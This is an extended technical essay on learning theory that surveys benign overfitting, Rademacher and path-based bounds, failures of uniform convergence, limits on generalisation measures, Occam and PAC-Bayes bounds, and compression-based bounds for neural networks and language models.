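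Suppose the inputs vary in ten main directions, each with variance 1, and in a million minor directions, each with variance 0.00001. Only the main directions affect the true value, and n = 1000. Each training input is a slightly different combination of the minor directions, almost unrelated to the others, so the learner can use them to absorb the noise in each training value separately. A fresh input has almost no overlap with those combinations, and the adjustments nearly cancel. If the noise has variance σ², they add only about

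(1000/1,000,000) · σ² = 0.001σ²

to the error. Estimating the ten main coefficients from 1000 noisy examples adds about 10/1000 of σ², or 0.01σ², as in ordinary regression. The minor directions also shrink the main coefficients by about 1%, which costs very little. The learner fits every noisy value exactly, and its excess risk from noise is still only about 1% of the noise variance. With 2000 minor directions instead of a million, fitting the noise would add an error about as large as the noise itself.

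The general theorem needs only the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. After setting aside the k largest, it measures how many directions of similar size remain in two ways:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …).

If N equal variances remain, both are N. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The noise then adds an excess risk of order

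σ² · ( k*/n + n/R_{k*} ).

In the example, k* is 10 and R_{k*} is a million, which gives the same two terms as before. Overfitting is benign if both terms tend to zero and the total variance divided by the largest variance is small compared with n. There must be few important directions and many more unimportant directions than examples, and the variances of the unimportant directions must not be too unequal.

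This is a strong condition on the data. For inputs with infinitely many directions and fixed variances of the form k^(−α)·(ln(k + 1))^(−β), Bartlett and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. Variances proportional to 1/k² fall so fast that too few directions are left to absorb the noise, while those proportional to 1/k have an infinite sum. Overfitting is benign for many more patterns of variances if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n.

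The choice of solution also matters. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, replace the sum of squares with other measures of size and find benign overfitting under similar conditions for a wide range of them. The sum of absolute values is an exception. When the inputs are scaled random signs, the solution that minimises this sum can have an excess risk that grows with more data, at least in proportion to σ² ln n. Earlier work had shown that overfitting with the same solution can be benign when the inputs are Gaussian.

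These conditions don't conflict with a worst-case lower bound, because an adversary can easily choose a distribution that violates them, for instance one with equal variance in n directions and none in the rest. They also leave the question open for deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues note that their assumptions fail even for very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (November 2026) reports rigorous accounts of double descent for linear, random-feature and kernel models, but no complete theory for deep networks.

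### How much does classical theory explain?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argues that classical theory, with its VC guarantee, is adequate only once there is enough data. With less data, many functions still fit, and how well the learner predicts depends on its inductive bias, meaning its preference among those functions. Skalse compares a network with 500,000 parameters to a polynomial of degree 500,000, each fitted to 50,000 data points. We would expect the polynomial to predict badly, yet the network predicts well.

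For networks, "enough data" can be a very large amount. If d is about 6.9 million, as W·L suggests for the plain CIFAR-10 network, then √(d/n) doesn't fall to 0.05 until n reaches about 2.8 billion images, 55,000 times the size of the training set. So even if we accept Skalse's division, almost everything people want to know about this network remains unexplained.

The post mainly criticises singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory treats a network as a Bayesian learner, which starts with probabilities over parameter settings and updates them on the data. Many settings compute the same function, and the theory measures how much of this redundancy surrounds each setting. With enough data, most of the probability goes to the most redundant of the best-fitting settings. Skalse objects that redundant settings need not compute simple functions. He describes an overparameterised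 model of polynomials in which, he argues, redundancy favours a more complicated function than the data require. A reply to the post says that the theory measures how hard a function is to represent with a given model's parameters, and was never meant to capture how simple the function itself is.

Defenders of singular learning theory also object to VC theory's worst-case approach. They argue that any bound covering a whole class must be poor when the class is as rich as the functions a large network can express, so a useful theory has to depend on the true distribution. Skalse agrees that VC theory doesn't explain why networks do well on limited data, but he objects that singular learning theory doesn't either, because it doesn't show why the functions networks tend to learn suit real data. His own explanation is that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated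 ones, and that SGD behaves roughly like a random choice among the settings that fit the training data.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows the effect of this preference by fitting a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. The polynomial describes both simple and complicated patterns reasonably well, and can still fit pure noise perfectly. The penalty doesn't rule out any polynomial, so it doesn't change the VC dimension. Wilson also uses a Gaussian process, a much older method, to reproduce the result of fitting partly wrong CIFAR-10 labels. He concludes that this behaviour isn't peculiar to neural networks and that, although VC dimension doesn't explain it, other long-standing bounds, which take the learner's preferences into account, do describe it.

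Sterkenburg and colleagues are more doubtful about explanations that rest on a preference for simple functions. A theorem in VC theory links the simplicity of a class to a guarantee for every distribution, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual classifier. How simple a classifier is depends on the language used to describe it. A preference for simple classifiers helps if the true pattern is simple in the same language, which is an assumption about the data.

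## Can a sharper general bound be tight for overparameterised models?

The VC bound is vacuous for large networks partly because it covers every classifier that the network's parameters can produce, on every possible set of inputs. Applying the same kind of proof to a smaller class, or replacing d with a measure of richness that depends on the data, can give a much smaller bound. But when a model is overparameterised, no formula based on the sample and the learned classifier comes close to the true risk for every learner and every distribution.

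### Measuring richness on the sample

The standard data-dependent measure is the Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a class can fit random noise on the inputs in the sample. Flip a fair coin for each training example, and let σᵢ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Let ℓᵢ(h) be 1 if the classifier h mislabels example i and 0 if it doesn't. The Rademacher complexity is

Rad = E[ sup_h (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ·ℓᵢ(h) ],

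where the average is over the coin flips. It is large if, for most outcomes of the coins, some classifier in the class errs mainly on the examples that came up heads. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, give the resulting guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap of every classifier in the class is at most

2·Rad + 3·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

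Suppose the data contain only ten distinct inputs, each appearing about 100 times in a sample of n = 1000. Even a network with a VC dimension in the millions can label these inputs in only 2¹⁰ ways, so its Rademacher complexity is at most about 0.04. For δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.20, whereas √(d/n) is far above 1.

Rad is not small on the CIFAR-10 photographs, because networks can fit random labels on them. If a class can fit every labelling of the sample, some classifier in it is wrong on exactly the examples whose coins came up heads. Rad is then 1/2, so the bound exceeds 1.

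### Limiting the size of the weights

One way to lower the Rademacher complexity is to limit the size of the weights. The hope is that a network needs larger weights to fit random labels than to fit real ones. Take linear functions ⟨w, x⟩ whose weight vector w has length at most B, on inputs of length at most R, and use the function's output in place of ℓᵢ. For given coin flips, the best w points in the direction of Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, so the supremum is B/n times the length of this sum. The random signs make the cross terms in its squared length cancel on average, which leaves at most nR². Hence

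Rad ≤ BR/√n.

With B = 10, R = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.1, whether the inputs have ten features or ten million.

A smaller class still has its own minimax risk. *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks* works it out for networks with s hidden ReLU units, at most k of them active on any input. Across n examples, there are at most kn pairs of an example and a unit active on it. A unit active on t examples can match the random signs only to order √t, so all s units together reach at most order √(s·kn). Dividing by n gives a Rademacher complexity of order √(sk/n), up to logarithmic factors, for fixed limits on the weights and inputs. The bound again doesn't depend on the number of input features.

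To find the minimax risk, the paper rescales the outputs to lie between −1 and 1 and uses a loss that changes linearly with the output. If the biases are comparable in size to the weights and there are enough input features, the minimax excess risk is of order

√(s/(kn)),

again up to logarithms. The hard distributions are biased coins once more. The adversary divides the units into s/k groups, each of which responds only to inputs in its own small region, and puts a slightly biased label at the centre of each region. The ratio s/k takes the place of d. With s = 10,000, k = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the rate is 0.01.

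If the units have no biases and at most k can be active at any point in a ball around the origin, then at most 2k units can ever be active there, because each one is active at exactly one of two opposite points. The Rademacher complexity therefore does not depend on s. Adding biases brings the dependence back, because different units can then be active in separate regions.

### Covering only the path that training takes

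Some recent bounds cover only the parameter settings that training visits, which avoids having to choose a norm limit in advance. According to Leroux and colleagues, most of them have the same form. With high probability, the largest generalisation gap along the path is at most of order

√( (C + I + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where C measures the complexity of the path and I measures how strongly the path depends on the sample. C may be the logarithm of the number of small balls it takes to cover the path. Other versions use the lengths of the lines in the shortest tree that connects all the visited points. A path that stays in a few tight clusters then counts as simpler than one that keeps moving into new regions.

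The term I is necessary because the set of classifiers now depends on the data. If we consider only the final classifier, the path is a single point and C is zero, so without I the bound would be of order √(ln(1/δ)/n) for every learner, including one that has memorised random labels.

Nobody has a usable bound on I for the training methods used in practice, such as SGD and Adam. The newest results in the survey replace I with a stability condition, under which changing one training example changes the losses along the path by at most β. The bound is then proportional to β^(1/3) and limits only the average gap. If β is of order 1/n, the rate is n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). For a million examples, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants.

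### Bounds that grow with more data

A useful bound should at least shrink as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some well-known bounds grew instead. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1024 on MNIST, using SGD on one example at a time, and stopped once the network classified 99% of the examples correctly by a margin of at least 10. The margin is the score of the correct digit minus the highest other score.

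The test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore divided the error by about 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by at least 4.8.

Both plotted bounds have √n in the denominator, but their numerators, which contain norms of the trained weights, grew faster. The distance of the weights from their random starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The product of the layers' spectral norms, which limits how much the network can magnify a difference between two inputs, grew in proportion to n. A VC bound based on the number of parameters would have been huge, but it would have fallen as 1/√n.

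Two networks that started from the same weights but trained on independent samples also ended up further apart as n grew, so measuring the distance from some better reference point wouldn't have solved the problem. But the bounds behaved better when SGD used larger batches, so the growth depends on the training settings.

### Uniform convergence can fail even for good classifiers

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any choice of class could give a useful bound. For a given distribution, the smallest class worth considering contains only the classifiers that the learner returns on a set of typical samples with total probability 1 − δ. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples in which every classifier in such a class can have risk below ε, yet uniform convergence gives a bound of at least 1 − ε.

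The simplest example is a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has a signal part 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a noise part z, drawn from a normal distribution in D dimensions with variance 32/D in each. The learner gives weights w₁ to the signal part and w₂ to the noise part, and predicts the sign of the total score. It starts from zero and takes one gradient step, which gives

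w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ.

Let n = 1000 and D = 1,000,000. On a fresh example, the signal adds 4 to the score in favour of the correct label. The noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of only about 1, because z is almost perpendicular to the noise in every training example. The classifier therefore misclassifies about 4 in 100,000 fresh examples. w₂ also contains each training example's own noise, which adds another 32 to that example's score in favour of the correct label.

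Suppose we reverse the noise part of every training example but keep the signal and the label. The signal still contributes 4 in favour of the correct label, but the noise contributes about 32 against it, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. The reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original because the normal distribution is symmetric. Leaving out one sample from every such pair would remove half of the total probability, but a set of typical samples can leave out at most δ, which is no more than 1/4. It must therefore contain some sample together with its reversal. A classifier with almost no risk then has an error of 100% on a typical sample, so the largest absolute gap is close to 1.

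They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label, the network misclassified all of the moved points, even with about 60,000 of them. They conjecture that SGD finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities whose locations depend on the training data. These irregularities rarely affect fresh examples but are enough to make uniform convergence fail.

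In both examples, the classifier's error on the altered sample is much *higher* than its risk. A guarantee of low risk needs to rule out only the opposite case, in which a bad classifier has a low training error. Bartlett and Long (2020) make this criticism in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the absolute gap between training error and risk. They reply that existing proofs limit both sides and are not easy to make one-sided.

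### Two ways to rescue uniform convergence

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second classifier g that resembles the learned classifier ĥ. The gap then splits into three parts:

L(ĥ) − Lₙ(ĥ) = ( L(ĥ) − L(g) ) + ( L(g) − Lₙ(g) ) + ( Lₙ(g) − Lₙ(ĥ) ).

If g belongs to a class with uniform convergence, the middle part is small, and other methods have to control the rest. In the linear example, setting w₂ to zero gives a surrogate classifier with few parameters and low risk. For benign overfitting in linear regression, Negrea and colleagues' surrogate is the solution that training would have found with noiseless labels. Nobody can compute this surrogate from real data, but the proof needs only that it exists.

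Nagarajan and Kolter had already said that a bound for the simplified classifier doesn't fully explain why the original one works. Negrea and colleagues accept this, and their decomposition separates the part of the gap that uniform convergence explains from the part it doesn't.

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) applies uniform convergence directly, but only to predictors with no training error. Like the earlier example of benign overfitting, its setting has a few features that matter and very many junk features. The risk of the solution with the smallest weights again approaches the noise variance σ², the lowest possible risk.

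The largest absolute gap over all predictors with weights no larger than this solution's tends to infinity. If we keep only the learner's typical outputs, the largest gap is still at least 3σ², for the same reason as in the linear classifier. A solution trained on data with the junk features reversed predicts the opposite of the noise in each original training value, so its error on the original sample is about 4σ², although its risk is σ².

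The result changes when the predictors must also fit the sample exactly. Among all such predictors whose weights are at most α times as large as the smallest solution's, the highest risk tends to

α²σ².

For α = 1 this is σ², so the bound is tight. If training finds a solution with weights 10% larger than necessary, its risk is at most about 1.21σ². The classical proof for the noiseless case also relies on the restriction to zero training error.

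Such a proof needs exactly the right constants. A bound of 2σ² instead of σ² would allow an excess risk as large as the noise, however much data there was. Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier general bound of this kind contains a factor of 200,000·ln³(n). In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) later proved a bound for predictors in any class that fit the sample exactly, provided the inputs are Gaussian. It recovers the earlier theorem on benign overfitting and also covers solutions that minimise the sum of absolute weights.

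### Bounds that depend only on the learned predictor

These tight bounds require knowing a lot about the inputs. Bartlett and Long asked what happens when a bound must hold for a broad range of distributions. They again study the linear regression solution with the smallest weights, and allow the bound on its excess risk to be any function of the learned predictor, n and δ. The only other condition is that the bound must not worsen too quickly as n grows.

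They prove that every such bound is sometimes very loose. For some distributions with Gaussian inputs, the excess risk is at most of order 1/√n with high probability, but the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant on at least half of all samples. If δ is small, this happens for most sample sizes.

The proof compares two sources of data. One draws each input from a benign high-dimensional distribution, so fresh inputs have almost no overlap with the training inputs. The other draws from a finite list of inputs sampled from that distribution. Suppose the list has 10,000 inputs and the training set has n = 1000. About 9% of fresh inputs then match an input that appeared exactly once in the training set. For these, the predictor returns that input's noisy training label, which doubles the expected squared error from σ² to 2σ². The excess risk is therefore at least about 0.09σ².

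When an input appears several times, the learned predictor depends only on the average of its values. The two sources therefore produce the same distribution of learned predictors after suitable adjustments to the noise and the sample size. A bound that is valid for the finite list must be large, and is then just as large for the benign source, where the excess risk is close to zero.

Someone who looked at the training set could tell these two sources apart, since 1000 draws from a list of 10,000 contain about 50 repeated pairs. Bartlett and Long's theorem doesn't cover bounds that use this information.

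### One sample and one classifier, but two different risks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* considers any formula that estimates the risk from the whole training set and the learned classifier. If a class has a large VC dimension d and the sample size n is at most d/2, no such formula can be within about 1/8 of the true risk, with high probability, for every learner and every noiseless distribution. An upper bound that was always tight would give an estimate this accurate, so no such bound exists.

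The earlier example of 1000 equally likely inputs with random labels and a sample of n = 500 shows why. One learner happens to favour the true labelling and returns it whenever it fits the sample, so its risk is zero. Another keeps the labels it has seen and picks the rest at random, which gives a risk of about 30%, as before. Both return a classifier that agrees with the sample and whose other labels look like coin flips. Any given pair of sample and classifier is equally likely with either learner, so we can't tell from the pair which learner produced the classifier.

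An estimate must be the same number in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 15 percentage points in one of them. A valid upper bound must hold in both cases, so it has to be about 30% or more, which is far too high when the classifier is perfect. The general figure of 1/8 follows in the same way. When n ≤ d/2, guessing gives a risk of at least about 1/4, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, and half of that is 1/8.

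The problem affects many learners. For large d, any estimate either fails at least half the time for learners that return the true labelling, or fails on about half of all combinations of an ERM learner and a labelling of the shattered inputs. In the paper's summary, the failure rate is at least 49% of combinations of a learner and a distribution. This percentage gives every labelling equal weight, as Wolpert's averages do, and almost all labellings have no pattern, so it doesn't mean that estimates fail on 49% of real tasks.

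For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the condition n ≤ d/2 requires a VC dimension of at least 100,000. The rough estimate W·L for the plain network is 6.9 million, but the random-label experiment alone supports a value of only about 24,800. A more general version of the theorem has no condition on d and requires only a collection of noiseless tasks that no learner can solve reliably from n examples. Randomly labelled photographs provide such a collection if the network can fit nearly all the labellings.

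The paper argues that its theorem covers many published bounds for large networks, including those based on Rademacher complexity, on various norms of the weights, and on how sharply the training error rises around the solution. This would help explain why an earlier experimental study of more than a dozen such bounds found none that was tight throughout. The paper acknowledges two possible objections. Particular bounds might contain hidden assumptions about the data or the learner, which would put them outside the theorem. A bound also might not need to be tight everywhere, since it is easy to check whether it is tight for a particular trained model. The paper recommends that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models state which distributions or learners it is meant for.

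### When the learner is known

The two learners in the example have different risks, so a formula that also depends on the learner might distinguish them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error is an accurate estimate of the risk for a learner that returns the same classifier whatever the data. But that learner is useless, and a learner that does well on some tasks can be much harder to assess.

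Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*. Each data point has 2ⁿ + 1 binary features. One feature always equals 1, and the others are fair coin flips. A fixed rule picks the feature with the highest average in the sample, and we want to estimate how often that feature equals 1 in fresh data. With probability about 37%, exactly one of the coin-flip features also equals 1 in all n data points. We then can't tell it apart from the constant feature, so the true frequency is equally likely to be 1 or 1/2. The best estimate is 3/4, which is wrong by 1/4 either way, even though we know how the rule works.

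*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* proves a general trade-off of this kind. If a learner does well on one set of tasks, and samples from these tasks are hard to distinguish from samples of other tasks that it can't learn, then no formula can reliably estimate its risk, even one that uses a complete description of the learner.

Parity functions show how this happens. A parity function indicates whether the number of 1s in a chosen subset of d input bits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned parity function has a risk of either 0 or 1/2. Suppose a learner prefers functions of the first n bits and receives n random examples. In about 29% of samples, exactly one preferred function fits, whatever the labels are. The learner returns that function, which has risk 0 if the true function is a preferred one and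 1/2 if it isn't, and the sample gives no way to tell which is the case.

For any learner with a preference of this kind and any n < d, every estimate can be wrong by at least 1/4 with probability 0.14. The result is stronger with 11 labels instead of two. The risk is then either 0 or 10/11, and every estimate can be wrong by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4. Guessing one of the two values would be wrong half the time. Neural networks can represent parity functions, and some specially designed networks can learn suitable subsets of these functions with SGD, but it is unclear how much these tasks have in common with recognising photographs.

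*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to every class of large VC dimension d. Each such class contains a set of classifiers that makes risk hard to estimate for any learner that returns a member of the set whenever one fits the sample. If n is at most √d/10, every estimate of such a learner's risk is wrong by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6, averaged over a suitable collection of noiseless distributions. This condition is much stricter than n ≤ d/2, allowing only 262 examples when d is 6.9 million. The case of n between √d and d remains open.

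They also prove that a learner has a tight bound if removing a block of training examples barely changes its loss. We can then train without some of the examples and use the error on those examples to estimate the error of the classifier trained on all of them. The condition concerns how the learner behaves on the given distributions and doesn't limit the VC dimension. Whether large networks satisfy it is a separate question, which *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies for networks that fit the data exactly with the smallest possible weights.

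Feldman and colleagues take a route other than stability. They consider a learner that trains a base classifier from a class of small VC dimension and then memorises every training example that the base classifier gets wrong. The learner makes no training errors whatever the labels are, so its training error can't be used to estimate its risk. It errs on a fresh input only if the base classifier is wrong there and the input did not appear in the training set. The estimate of how often this happens is the number of training examples that the base classifier gets wrong and whose input appears only once, divided by the total number of training examples. Inputs that appear only once are counted because a held-out example would have been new to the learner exactly when its input appears nowhere else in the sample. If the base classifier errs on 800 of 10,000 training examples, and 300 of those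 inputs appear only once, the estimated risk is 3%.

The mean squared error of this estimate is of order d·ln(n/d)/n, where d is the VC dimension of the base class. This holds for every distribution and every fixed labelling of the inputs, even though the complete learner can fit any such labelling.

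## Which guarantees hold for large models, and how do they escape the lower bound?

Some guarantees are small even for large models. Like the VC bound, they hold for every distribution, but their size depends on which classifier the learner returns. Before seeing the data, we divide a fixed amount of probability among the classifiers, and those that receive more get tighter guarantees.

### The Occam bound

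Give each classifier h in a finite or countable class a prior probability π(h), so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. For one fixed classifier, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

P( L(h) − Lₙ(h) > t ) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

For finite classes, the union bound split the failure probability δ into equal shares. This time, give each classifier the share π(h)·δ and choose t so that e^(−2nt²) equals that share:

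t(h) = √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h, including the one the learner picks after seeing the data, has a generalisation gap of at most t(h). This is the Occam bound, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations. If all classifiers have the same prior probability, it becomes the standard bound for a finite class, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out.

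The only condition on the prior is that it doesn't depend on the sample. It doesn't have to be true. Wilson stresses that the learner need not use it and that a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but still valid.

The bound also limits excess risk if the learner picks the classifier with the smallest sum Lₙ(h) + t(h). That sum is then no larger than the sum for a best classifier h*, whose training error is unlikely to be far above L*. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the excess risk is at most

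t(h*) + √( ln(1/δ)/(2n) ),

which is small if the best classifier had a high prior probability.

### How an unequal prior fits the lower bound

The hard distributions for VC classes use all 2^d labellings of d shattered points. An equal prior gives each labelling probability 2^(−d), so the gap is at most

√( (d·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

For fixed δ, this is of order √(d/n), which is again the VC rate. With d = 10, n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.07.

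An unequal prior lowers the bound for some labellings and raises it for others. For the earlier example of 1000 equally likely inputs and a sample of n = 500, the table gives the largest gap that the Occam bound allows at δ = 0.05, depending on which classifier the learner returns.

| Prior | Classifier labels every input 1 | Classifier labels 20 inputs 0 | Classifier labels 500 inputs 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
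| Equal for all labellings | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Half on "every input is 1", the rest shared equally | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Equal for each number of 0s, then equal among labellings with that number | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.84 |

Giving a few labellings a higher prior probability barely loosens the bound for the others, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the prior. But no prior can give most labellings a high probability. Here, a gap below 1/2 requires a prior probability of at least 2^(−356), and at most 2³⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings can have that much. This agrees with the lower bound, since a learner that can only guess the unseen labels errs 30.3% of the time on average over all labellings.

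An adversary who knows the prior can choose a labelling with low prior probability. The Occam bound still holds, but its value is large, and the user sees this on calculating it. The VC bound is known before training, whereas the final value of the Occam bound is known only afterwards. The Occam bound can also be far above the true risk, as any general estimate of risk must sometimes be. For the earlier learner that happened to favour the true labelling, the bound is about 0.83 although the risk is zero.

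Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, show the effect of the prior on a real task. The classifiers are written instructions for a language model to detect hate speech, and a language model's probability for each instruction serves as the prior. When the model computing the prior had no context, their search selected "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" When that model was given a one-line description of the task, the search selected "Is this hate speech?", whose prior probability was about e^(−17) instead of e^(−45). For 160 examples and 90% confidence, the bound on the error rate fell from 0.73 to 0.47, and the measured test error fell from 0.15 to 0.11.

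### Short files as high prior probabilities

For neural networks, a convenient prior comes from data compression. Fix a way of encoding classifiers as strings of bits in which no complete string is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then states that the numbers 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities. A classifier with a code of C bits has a gap of at most

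√( (C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The code must be short compared with the number of examples. A code with one bit per example only bounds the gap by 0.59, which is useless for two labels, and a bound of 0.1 requires about one bit for every 35 examples. For the plain CIFAR-10 network with 1.73 million parameters, trained to separate animals from vehicles, the bound is about 20 if each parameter takes 32 bits. To reach 0.1 with 50,000 images, the classifier would have to fit into 180 bytes.

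The ideal code length is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the classifier. Nobody can compute it in general, but the size of any actual file that encodes the classifier is an upper limit. Wilson's method is to train a network by any means, measure its training error, compress it, and put the file size into the formula, adding a small term of about 2 ln C to the numerator to mark where the file ends. The decompression program adds nothing to the code length if it was fixed in advance. If the user tries K ways of compressing the network and keeps the best, recording the choice adds another log₂ K bits.

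### From one classifier to many

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds extend this idea to a distribution Q over classifiers, which may depend on the data. They replace ln(1/π(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖π), which measures how much Q differs from the prior π.

The extension takes one step. Let g(h) be the generalisation gap of h, or zero if the gap is negative. Hoeffding's inequality implies that for each fixed h, the average of e^(2(n−1)g(h)²) over samples is at most n. This remains true if we also average over classifiers from the prior, so for a given sample the prior average exceeds n/δ with probability at most δ. A standard inequality then moves from the prior to Q: for any function f, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖π) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under π. With f = 2(n−1)g², this limits the average gap under Q to

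√( (KL(Q‖π) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ),

simultaneously for every Q.

If Q puts all its probability on one classifier h, the divergence is ln(1/π(h)) and the bound is the same as the Occam bound, apart from a small term in ln(n). Spreading Q over many good classifiers makes the bound smaller. Suppose 1,024 classifiers have equal prior probability and 256 of them fit the data well. The divergence is ln(1024) = 6.9 if Q picks one of them, but only ln(4) = 1.4 if Q chooses uniformly at random among the 256. The guarantee then covers only the average risk of those 256 classifiers.

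### The first useful bounds for networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy used this effect to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than examples. John Langford and Rich Caruana had applied the method in 2001 to networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy started from weights found by SGD, let Q be a normal distribution around them, and adjusted its centre and its spread in each direction to minimise the bound. If many nearby settings of the weights fit the data almost equally well, Q can be wide and stay closer to the prior.

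The task was a two-label version of MNIST. The bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%, while the error rate measured on held-out images was about 3%. The bounds apply to a network that draws new weights from Q for each prediction.

Compression made such bounds possible for larger problems. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used a standard procedure for training and compressing networks, and described the resulting bounds as "far from tight". *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) trained networks only within a small random subspace of their parameters and then rounded the result. This reduced the compressed network used for the best ImageNet bound from 358 to 46.3 kilobytes. With 1.28 million training images, the simple formula above limits the gap for a network of that size to about 32 percentage points.

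### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, in nats, is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, giving every token equal probability yields a loss of ln(50,000), or about 11 nats, so a bound above that is vacuous.

Tokens in a text aren't independent examples, since each depends on those before it. Whole documents come closer to independence, but large models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, therefore bound a different average. They keep every context in the training text as it is and ask what the expected loss would be if the next token were drawn afresh. Their bound on this loss exceeds the training loss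 by at most

C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss added by rounding).

V is the vocabulary size, and C is the model's code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens (plus a negligible term). Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The term √(2C) comes from mixing a small amount of uniform guessing over the vocabulary into the model's predictions, which keeps the loss from being unbounded when a confident prediction is wrong.

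The usual compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 3 bits then gives C of roughly 1/9. Finzi and colleagues estimate the four terms at 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, which total about 1.8 nats. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is roughly 3.8, well below the vacuous level of 11. But the true gap is much smaller than 1.8 nats when a model trains on each text only once, so the bound is still almost twice the measured loss.

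The largest term in earlier token-level bounds had √C instead of C. The improvement comes from using the loss's actual variation, not only its largest possible value.

They calculated the bound at 4 bits per parameter for Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left out the largest model because its rounding failed. The bound fell as the models grew because the training loss, the variation in the loss and the damage from rounding all decreased. C stayed the same, since it depends only on bits per parameter and tokens per parameter, both of which were fixed.

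### Requential coding

Rounding parameters gives a code whose length grows with the network, however little the network has learned. Prequential coding instead transmits the training data and lets the receiver repeat the training. This code's length doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but the code must specify the exact text, including everything unpredictable in it. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) avoids both problems by transmitting training data that the network itself generates.

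The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network, the student, and the same random seed. The sender also has a teacher, usually a network of the same design that is training on real text. Each step works as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered list of possible training batches. The shared seed makes the list the same for both sides.
2. The sender chooses a batch by a rule under which the chosen batch follows the teacher's distribution.
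3. The sender transmits only the number of that batch.
4. Both sides train their copy of the student on it.

The receiver can rebuild the final student from these numbers without access to the teacher or the real text. Each step takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher and the student, so it takes few bits when the two make similar predictions.

Suppose the student assigns equal probability to 0 and 1, while the teacher produces 1s three quarters of the time. Under the student's predictions, specifying a particular sequence of 1000 symbols takes 1000 bits, but if any sequence drawn from the teacher's distribution will do, specifying one takes only about 189 bits.

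For compute-optimal language models, the code takes close to one bit per parameter. With V = 50,000 and 20 tokens per parameter, going from 4 bits to 1 reduces the term C·ln V from 1.5 to 0.38 nats, and √(2C) from 0.53 to 0.26. The resulting bounds are lower than with 4-bit rounding, even if rounding doesn't increase the model's loss.

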